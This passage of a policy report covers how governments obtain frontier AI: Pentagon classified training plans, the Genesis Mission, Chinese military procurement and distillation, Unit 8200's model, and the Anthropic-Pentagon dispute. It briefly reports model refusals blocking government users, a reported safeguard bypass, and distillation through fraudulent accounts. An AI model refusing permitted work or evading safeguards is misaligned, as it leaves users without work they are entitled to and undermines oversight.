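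Around the same time, a defense official described discussions about going further than hosting, with secure sites where companies could train military versions of their models on secret material, according to OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, which relays *MIT Technology Review*. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that companies would train copies of their models in a data center cleared for classified projects. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, that only company staff with security clearances could see it, and that trials on unclassified data would come first.

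Until then, companies' models had been allowed to read classified documents but not to train on them. A model keeps nothing from a report it reads once the session ends, but if it trains on the report, it may retain parts of it in its weights, and a later user without clearance for the report could extract them. The Pentagon would therefore probably need separate versions for different levels of secrecy, and each would need retraining whenever the company released a better base model.

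This plan would not make the Pentagon a model builder by Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test, because the company would still decide when to train the underlying model. Owning the data would not automatically give the Pentagon the trained copy, and suppliers would have good reason to keep it. Still, a frontier model trained further on decades of battlefield reports and intercepted messages would probably outperform the public version at military analysis, and no commercial competitor could lawfully obtain the data.

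Anthropic had already taken a smaller step in this direction. In June 2025 it announced Claude Gov, a set of models it built for national security customers that the public could not buy. The models refused fewer requests involving classified material and handled intelligence documents better.

### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to a large model built by the state is the Genesis Mission, a project of the Energy Department, a civilian agency. The White House launched it in November 2025 to apply AI to science, aiming to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reported that several federal agencies were contributing. The mission's $5 billion has to pay for much more than computing, and even all of it would not cover one year of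 a computing cluster like OpenAI's in Abilene.

Much of that money is going to research teams. By the summer, the department had made 278 awards from a $293 million funding call, or about $1 million each if it spends the full sum. By October the first year's total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Some have accused Darío Gil, the official in charge, of taking money from the department's other research to pay for Genesis, which he disputes.

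Companies are supplying a large part of the technology. In October 2026 the White House announced that 11 of them had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also made commitments. Credits probably cost a company less than their stated value, since customers can use them on machines that would otherwise sit idle. Even so, frontier labs and their suppliers are subsidizing a government AI program, whereas the government paid for the Manhattan Project.

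On August 7, 2026, the Department of Energy opened the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which will bring together companies, national laboratories and universities to develop open-weight models for science, according to Sina's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026). The department plans to develop the first model, Genesis-Science-1, with the American start-up Arcee. It would have about a trillion parameters.

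A trillion parameters does not by itself put a model at the frontier, because capability also depends on the amount of computing used in training and the quality of the data. The Chinese company Moonshot released an open-weight model of that size in July 2025. Arcee said in January 2026 that it had spent about $20 million on Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model. The smallest program that could follow the frontier would cost the Pentagon about $7.5 billion in computing. Genesis-Science-1 could cost many times as much as Trinity Large and still cost far less than $7.5 billion.

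The department has published a plan and invited applications but has not released the model. An earlier project is a reason for caution. In May 2023 Intel and Argonne National Laboratory announced a family of scientific models with up to a trillion parameters, to run on Argonne's Aurora supercomputer. Over the next two years the researchers worked mostly on versions with about 7 billion parameters. The new plan has better odds because Arcee has already trained a model within a factor of three of the target size.

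Genesis-Science-1 might count as state-led if the Department of Energy controls its training. It would still be a poor source of military advantage because the department intends to publish the weights, so China's army could download them on the same day as the Pentagon. The department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists national security among the program's aims, alongside energy and basic science. The department's nuclear weapons laboratories could fine-tune a private copy on secret data, but any other agency could do the same with any open-weight model.

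### How long new models take to arrive

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy ordered that the military get access to new commercial AI models within 30 days of their release. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* describes the order as a decision to follow companies rather than lead them. The strategy's seven flagship projects fit that description, since none of them involves training a frontier model. They cover drone swarms, battle-management agents, simulation, intelligence, deterrence, the GenAI.mil portal and office automation.

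It is hard to measure how close the Pentagon has come because its announcements usually name a product, such as "Gemini for Government", but not the model version. The table lists the cases with usable dates. The dates for classified use of GPT-4 and Claude come from a May 2024 Bloomberg report and a November 2024 joint announcement by Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon.

| Model or product | Public release | Arrival on unclassified networks | Arrival on classified networks | Access lag |
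|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | No firm date | Early May 2024, for testing | About 14 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | No firm date | November 2024 | About 4½ months |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 6, 2024 | By early March 2025, in CamoGPT | No firm date | 3 months at most |
| ChatGPT for the military | Announced February 9, 2026 | August 31, 2026 | By about July 2026, in Maven | Nearly 7 months from announcement to GenAI.mil |

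None of these met the 30-day target, although the first three arrived before it existed. Forecast International gives 18 months for GPT-4, but that appears to be how long Microsoft worked on its top-secret system, which it began before OpenAI released the model. Much of the delay came from the one-time work of building a version of Microsoft's cloud with no internet connection. Llama arrived fastest because the Army could download the weights without negotiating with Meta or waiting for it to adapt a product.

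ChatGPT is the fairest test so far of deployment lag. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the project on February 9, and users got access 203 days later, on August 31. Some accounts make deployment look faster than it was. In February, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* described Grok as already part of the portal, but DefenseScoop reported in August that it had only just arrived. The underlying models also improved during those months, so measuring from the public release date of the version that went live on August 31 would give a different lag.

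The classified version seems to have come first. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI agreed on February 27 to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network (*OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, 2026). On September 10, Michael told reporters that the Maven systems had switched from Claude "months ago" and that their users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT (Vincent). The Pentagon had to replace a model that was already supporting operations, and it moved faster than it did for an office tool, so priority may affect the lag as much as secrecy does.

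The next few releases will be more informative because OpenAI, Google and xAI have now cleared security testing for GenAI.mil, so updates to approved products should take less time than the first versions did. If new models still arrive months late, the target was unrealistic or the Pentagon did not enforce it. The portal may also spread to other networks. Mazol said in September that the department planned to offer frontier models on SIPRNet, on the top-secret network JWICS and inside special access programs, which have even tighter restrictions.

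A short lag alone would not make the military's AI tools as useful as commercial ones. The official who worked twelve times faster with Claude at home complained, among other things, about being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil. That complaint seems to conflict with the Department of War's report that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform within six months.

The two accounts can both be true if they use "agent" differently. The Pentagon's description of its ChatGPT release lists chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, with other features to follow. A custom GPT is a saved set of instructions and documents that helps with a repeated task, such as filling out a travel form. Programmers usually use "agent" to mean software that can open files, run code and act in other programs without a person approving each step. Staff have probably built many of the simpler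 kind, while the official wanted the more powerful one. The restriction has a purpose, because an agent with access to an inbox could leak or delete its contents.

Classified networks are even more limiting. Collen Roller, who created NIPRGPT, said working on one is "like working in a barren wasteland" because there is no open internet (GovCIO Media's *How Federal Agencies Are Building Secure, Mission-Ready GPTs*). A model there cannot look up current information or fetch a software library unless someone has already brought them across. A small industry handles this work. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded Ask Sage, told Fortune that making AI secure enough for government was probably a $2 billion market, though his company sells in it.

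### What outsiders cannot observe

Intelligence agencies are the least visible users. In May 2024 the Associated Press reported that thousands of analysts were using Osiris, a CIA-developed chatbot that combined models from several commercial suppliers and worked with unclassified and publicly available data. Microsoft's top-secret version of GPT-4 could read an agency's files but could not learn from them. Both examples follow the military's pattern of wrapping a company's model in government software, but they may not be typical, because officials chose which examples to discuss.

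The Air Force would not publish the architecture of NIPRGPT, an unclassified chatbot built on other organizations' models, so official silence about a system does not mean that it is unusually advanced. The strongest public evidence against a hidden program is the plan to train models on classified data. Reporters and the official they quoted presented it as new in March 2026, which suggests that the Pentagon had not routinely fine-tuned companies' models on classified data before. However, few Pentagon officials outside the NSA know about the NSA's most sensitive work, so this evidence is weaker for programs there.

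The NSA once had a secret lead in recognizing speech in intercepted calls. By the mid-2000s, it had software that turned phone conversations into rough, searchable text, while the public had little beyond dictation programs that worked best after learning a single speaker's voice. The public learned the extent of this work in May 2015, when The Intercept reported on documents that Edward Snowden had leaked.

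## China and other states

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so China's armed forces can use them without asking permission. A military unit downloads a model, installs it on a closed network and hires a contractor to build software around it. As in the United States, companies build the strongest models and the military adopts them later. The best-documented exception is in Israel, where a military intelligence unit reportedly trained an Arabic-language model on intercepted conversations.

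### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing on civilian companies, universities and technology to strengthen its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In 1978 Deng Xiaoping had instead encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well, partly to make them more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defense policy. Officials now use the phrase less in public, but the policy's goals have not changed, according to McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*.

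A study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) covers 2,857 notices in which the PLA named the winners of AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. It defines AI broadly, from language models to drones and logistics software. Of the 1,560 winners, 338 won at least two contracts, and 243 of those were firms that declared no state ownership. These firms won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutes did.

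State-owned companies won larger contracts, averaging about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for firms without declared state ownership. Eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 92 contracts and the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group with 90. Among firms without declared state ownership, only the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital won 20 or more.

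"Private" is an imprecise label here because McFaul and colleagues relied on companies' descriptions of themselves. An earlier CSET study found that most of the PLA's AI suppliers were private companies founded after 2010, but that many had received equipment, staff or capital from the state.

This spending is too small to buy a frontier model. The 2,090 notices that listed a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, less than 2% of the cost of OpenAI's data center in Abilene. The total excludes classified contracts, but even if those were worth ten times as much, the combined sum would cover less than a fifth of that cost.

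### What the tenders ask for

Requests for bids contain more detail than award notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many others were for software to help commanders make decisions, which the PLA hopes will make up for weaknesses it sees in its officers. None was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments.

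Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by type of AI, so figures for particular models come from other sources. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of PLA procurement documents calling for DeepSeek-based tools in about six months of 2025, and reported that private firms won most of the contracts. In its own search that year, Reuters found a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen. It could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen, according to BusinessWorld.

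Later requests named more companies. The table combines examples from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* with records that two US House committees published in November 2026, as described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

| Date of request | Models named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Military office network |
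| March 2025 | DeepSeek "and other large models" | Cyber training range |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Modeling electromagnetic and infrared signatures |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document analysis, flight paths |
| January 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek | Command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, MiniMax | Software and agents on a closed network |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions |
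| July 2026 | DeepSeek | Cyber training range |

The two requests for cyber ranges, where staff practice attacking and defending computer systems, both called for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". They may be two stages of one project, in which case a count of documents would include it twice.

Some Chinese models are also built on American ones. DeepSeek's best-known 70-billion-parameter model is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further on answers from its own model. The laboratory that asked for "DeepSeek-70B" in May 2025 was therefore probably asking for an adapted American model. It wanted to run the model on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which US rules barred from export to China.

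A request shows what a unit wanted, but the unit may not have received it or may no longer use it. Evidence of actual use is more limited. In *Artificial Eyes* (2025), Recorded Future judged that Chinese military intelligence was likely using DeepSeek, based on a defense contractor's claim to have supplied it. Some PLA researchers have published warnings that DeepSeek's models sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, and others have warned that tests on small samples could not establish how reliable the models were.

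### Does any Chinese military institute train near the frontier?

Chinese military researchers adapt models themselves, but the known examples are small. In June 2024 six researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence and operational questions. According to The Japan Times (2024), they built it on Llama 2 13B, which Meta had released about a year earlier. They added about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny amount for the field. They wrote that ChatBIT beat models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but Daily Maverick (2024) reported that they did not explain how they measured performance or whether the military had put it into service.

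Some Chinese military researchers have used distillation, training their own models on the answers of closed American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, including over 60 that the Jamestown Foundation had analyzed. In one, members of PLA Unit 96941 wanted software that could summarize sensitive military code, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). They could not send classified material to a foreign company, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize other code and trained a domestic model on the results, to run inside military networks. On this one task, they found no significant difference in quality between the domestic model's summaries and those of GPT-3.5, a commercial model from 2022.

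Other researchers shrank image-recognition models to fit on drones that lose contact with their operators. A military might reasonably value this more than a better general model, because a targeting system that works through jamming is useful even if it can do nothing else.

Cheung (2026) cautions in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* that papers appear one to two years after the work, so they show the minimum the PLA can do now. Secrecy adds to the uncertainty. Reuters described Unit 96941 as a military intelligence and cyberwarfare unit, but Cheung thinks its number suggests it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's nuclear missiles. Since outsiders disagree even about which branch a published team works for, they probably don't know about the teams that do not publish.

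McFaul and Bresnick nevertheless conclude that companies, rather than the government, are building China's most capable models. CNAS (2026) names seven leading developers, all of them companies: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. Chinese chipmakers and cloud companies would probably notice a secret government rival, though Beijing could keep them quiet more easily than Washington could silence American suppliers.

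Chinese state institutions have led in computing before. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology built Tianhe-2, ranked the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, announced WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Tang Jie, who led that project, also co-founded Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who worked on it, later started Moonshot. State-backed research helped produce China's frontier companies, which have since moved ahead of the state institutions.

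### Could Beijing take over the labs?

Many American officials assume that Chinese labs already belong to the state in practice. Beijing has strong legal and political powers over companies. A 2017 law requires Chinese organizations to support the state's intelligence work. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), from the Select Committee on China, argues that Beijing wants to control the full range of AI technology, partly to strengthen its military.

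The state also helps to fund the labs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in the joint report with the Select Committee, says leading developers survive heavy losses with money from state investment funds and state-owned shareholders, along with subsidized computing power. The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The report is partly advocacy, because the chairmen were arguing for tighter restrictions on Chinese models.

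A mid-2026 essay in the Cairo Review argues, by contrast, that Beijing has little reason to seize a lab. Officials can already steer labs through licensing, procurement and access to computing, and a takeover could drive away researchers and slow the work. The essay found no evidence that Chinese labs were deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex, while American labs had models on classified networks and Anthropic had engineers inside the NSA.

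China's record suggests that the state is more likely to steer technology companies than to seize them. Even during the crackdown that began with Ant Group, regulators fined and restructured technology companies but left them operating as companies, and Alibaba went on to build Qwen. The visits to Zhipu are the strongest evidence for seizure, but they are also consistent with steering.

Much of the apparent distance between Chinese labs and the PLA exists because the labs release their model weights openly, so the PLA can use the models without working with the labs. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test for a state-led project requires both access to the finished models and control over training. The PLA already has access, as everyone does. If Beijing decided which labs received computing power, it would also have much of the control, without owning the labs.

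That arrangement could change if labs kept their best weights private, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The PLA would then need agreements with the labs, as the Pentagon does, although a Chinese lab would find it much harder to insist on usage restrictions.

### Rented chips and copied answers

US export rules limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, but until November 2026 they could rent the restricted chips in data centers abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

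Scarcer chips strengthen the case for pooling them in one national project. Competing labs run many of the same experiments. A single project would avoid some of that duplication and could use more chips for one training run.

But the rule also gives Beijing more control without any such project. Beijing could not fully control chips abroad, and The Cairo Review lists heavy use of offshore clusters among what might provoke harder measures. If labs have to use computing power in China, they will depend more on state-backed data centers and on officials' decisions about who gets chips. Beijing can then favor two or three labs and let the rest shrink. Officials seem willing to accept slower progress for self-reliance, since they have also discouraged labs from using foreign chips that Washington would let them buy.

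The dispute over distillation matters because it bears on how much it costs to catch up. The House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities its companies extracted from American models, including through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks that hid where requests came from. China rejects such accusations, and Moonshot denied building its Kimi K3 model this way. Cheung, whose research documents the practice, calls its role important but "not decisive".

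If the committees are right and American companies manage to block distillation, Chinese labs will have to pay for more of the experiments themselves. Some could not afford to, so mergers or a state-run consortium would look more attractive. If Cheung is right, blocking distillation would slow the labs without forcing them to combine.

Beijing also benefits from leaving distillation to companies. It can deny responsibility for what Moonshot or DeepSeek does, but a national laboratory that used false accounts to copy American models would cause a much more serious diplomatic dispute. Beijing could also help the companies without replacing them. One legal scholar at Xiangtan University has proposed that it let Chinese developers distill foreign models for a set fee, even if the foreign companies object.

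The November rule and the distillation dispute make a Chinese state project somewhat more likely, but they make state rationing of chips among surviving companies even more likely. A war over Taiwan, or an American breakthrough that Chinese labs could not match, would be a stronger reason to merge those companies.

### An Israeli model built on intercepted speech

In March 2025 *The Guardian*, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200 was developing a large language model. The unit is part of the Israeli army and is the country's main signals-intelligence service. It trained the model on Arabic phone calls and text messages collected through surveillance of Palestinians in the occupied territories. It wanted a tool like ChatGPT that could answer analysts' questions about the people it was monitoring.

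The unit had reason to train its own model because commercial models of the time had learned Arabic mostly from formal writing on the internet, where the dialects spoken in Gaza and the West Bank rarely appear. No company could lawfully collect millions of private conversations in those dialects. A former military intelligence technologist who said he had overseen the work told a 2024 conference in Tel Aviv that it required "psychotic amounts" of data.

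*+972* put the collection at about 100 billion words, which is enormous for intercepted speech but small for a frontier model. Meta used more than 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, to train Llama 3, which it released in April 2024. The unit had only one or two percent as much text. A model trained mainly on that material might understand Gazan phone calls better than any commercial product but still be poor at writing code or planning a long task.

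The project also needed civilian skills. The unit recruited reservists with experience in language models, and the head of the Israeli developer AI21 Labs confirmed that some of his staff had worked on the project during reserve duty.

The Unit 8200 case shows that a military can lead in AI without approaching the frontier if it has a task that depends on data nobody else can lawfully obtain, and commercial models perform badly without that data. The data will probably stay useful longer than the model. General models have since improved at spoken Arabic, and an agency that trained one further on the same intercepts would probably get better results than Unit 8200 did in 2024. The Pentagon's plan to let companies train on classified material follows the same reasoning.

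The report is based on the conference talk and on former officials who spoke anonymously. The officials knew how the unit built the model, but the journalists could not establish whether analysts were using it or how often it was wrong. Soldiers might arrest or attack someone because the software misread a conversation. Leaks also tend to come from projects that trouble the people working on them, so they are a poor guide to how common such models are. Journalists might never learn of a similar model aimed at foreign military radio traffic.

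### Europe's armies look for suppliers they can trust

France has gone furthest in Europe toward a domestic supplier of military AI. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company and Europe's best-known developer of language models. The agreement covers the armed services and several public research bodies, including the atomic energy commission. The ministry's defense AI agency oversees it, and the models run on French infrastructure.

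France remains a customer under this arrangement, since Mistral decides what to train and when. The ministry gains a supplier subject to French law and models that run where no foreign company can switch them off, but Mistral's best models trail the American frontier. The independence is also incomplete, since in 2024 the ministry chose the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecom company Orange over the French firm Atos to build its classified AI supercomputer.

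*How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) found that many governments are now willing to pay more, or accept less mature technology, to reduce their dependence on foreign AI suppliers. Recent events have given them reasons. In March 2025 Washington suspended Ukraine's wartime access to commercial satellite images that it had been providing. In 2026 the US government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to its Fable 5 model because of a reported way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review argues that such episodes make Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad, because Washington cannot withdraw them. NATO armies would have security objections to Chinese models, which leaves them with American and European open-weight models.

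Other European forces have accepted dependence on American suppliers. NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System in 2025, and Britain's defense ministry signed a £400 million contract with Google that year for cloud services isolated from the public internet. Isolation protects their data, but they would still need the American supplier for updates.

The United Arab Emirates has trained its own models through the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center in Abu Dhabi. The institute released Falcon 180B in September 2023, after training it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. The model briefly topped a widely used ranking of open models but was well behind GPT-4. Within about a year, open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba had overtaken it. The institute has kept releasing models, most of them much smaller.

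## Contracts and courts: who sets the terms

China's army can download the best Chinese models without asking their makers, but the Pentagon has to agree on terms with the companies that train the best American ones. In 2026 it fell out with Anthropic over two restrictions in a contract. The emails and memos both sides filed in court show in unusual detail how much power a military buyer has over a frontier lab. The Pentagon took more than six months to replace Anthropic's Claude, and federal judges disagreed about whether it could also blacklist the company.

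### Two limits in a contract

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won agreements of the same size that summer. But Claude was the only AI model approved for classified work until early 2026, Ma (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*.

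Anthropic gave the military looser rules than it gave its commercial customers. The military's rules allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", roughly the use of weapons that attack without a person's approval. Anthropic could not see what military users typed into Claude and had no technical way to block a prohibited use.

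In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal. The Pentagon said Anthropic would first have to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons on its own. He also argued that Congress had written surveillance law before AI made it possible to learn so much about so many people.

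Michael worried about losing access to Claude. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir, whose software the military used to run Claude, whether the raid had involved the model. Anthropic called the question routine. Ma reports that Michael took it as a threat and wondered what would happen if the software would not work during the next raid. When he told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's leaders realized they had no other supplier.

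On January 9, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without limits.

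Anthropic publicly refused on February 26, after offering several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, his statement would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as answering customers' emails.

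Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and days later the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Claude from all its systems. But on March 4 Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day he announced that there was no active negotiation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

### Two laws and two rulings

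Hegseth based the designation on two laws. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, review decisions under the newer law.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
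| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
| Result | Designation struck down | Claude stays barred from Pentagon systems |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin read the 2010 law as covering secret attacks by an enemy, not a supplier's open refusal of a contract term. She also found little evidence of danger. The government's whole case rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a battle. Anthropic answered that a model does not change once deployed and that the company cannot access it, and the government offered no contrary evidence.

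The Pentagon then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version of Claude. Lin replied that the department tests each version and decides whether to install it. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

Lin concluded that the real motive was to punish Anthropic for publicly criticizing the government, which violates the First Amendment. Michael's memo listed the company's conduct "through the press" among the reasons. Lin also thought that officials who feared sabotage would not have kept negotiating a contract or discussed using Anthropic's Mythos. She also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government admitted that Hegseth's order had no legal basis.

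The D.C. Circuit had seemed more willing to trust the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, citing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Lin would treat that opacity as a reason not to single out Anthropic.

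Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, held in the September opinion that the 2018 law does not require bad intentions. The definition, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. On that reading, a company that trains its model to decline certain tasks is manipulating the product to deny its use.

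Katsas accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch but thought this did not resolve the problem, because the military will need newer versions of Claude, and each will arrive with whatever limits Anthropic has trained into it. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that, according to the opinion, Claude's built-in limits had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. That is the Pentagon's best evidence, though in the one case Lin described in detail, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic fixed the problem.

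The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, concluding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and that the company's views on AI regulation played no part. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" covers only deceptive acts meant to subvert a system, because it comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She did not think Congress meant the law to punish a supplier for honestly enforcing restrictions that the government disliked. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade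 group that supported Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint.

The difference between the laws explains only part of the split. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 definition, but the judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted.

The different scope of the two cases may explain more. Lin reviewed the president's ban and the order to contractors as well as the designation, and a ban on unrelated business is hard to explain as a precaution against bad software. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from Pentagon systems, which a refused contract term could explain.

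Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to stop buying Claude. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, pointed out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but instead chose a law it had rarely used. The litigation will therefore determine how far a government customer can go beyond ending its purchases.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He based this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018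 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal the August ruling too. Neither side had announced a settlement.

The surviving designation may affect more business than it legally covers. The Justice Department told the California court that the designation under the 2010 law would not stop contractors from using Claude for non-military work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But after the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers, advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

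### The replacements and their terms

On February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the classified network. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but said it still ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. It also said it kept the models in the cloud, where its safety software and cleared staff could oversee them.

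The two companies' limits sounded alike but worked differently. OpenAI's published wording on weapons applied where law or Pentagon policy already required human control, so the Pentagon could loosen the limit by changing its policy. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more. After public criticism, OpenAI added wording within days against deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", according to the California order. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned over the weapons and surveillance issues.

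On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop could not establish how many already had security approval.

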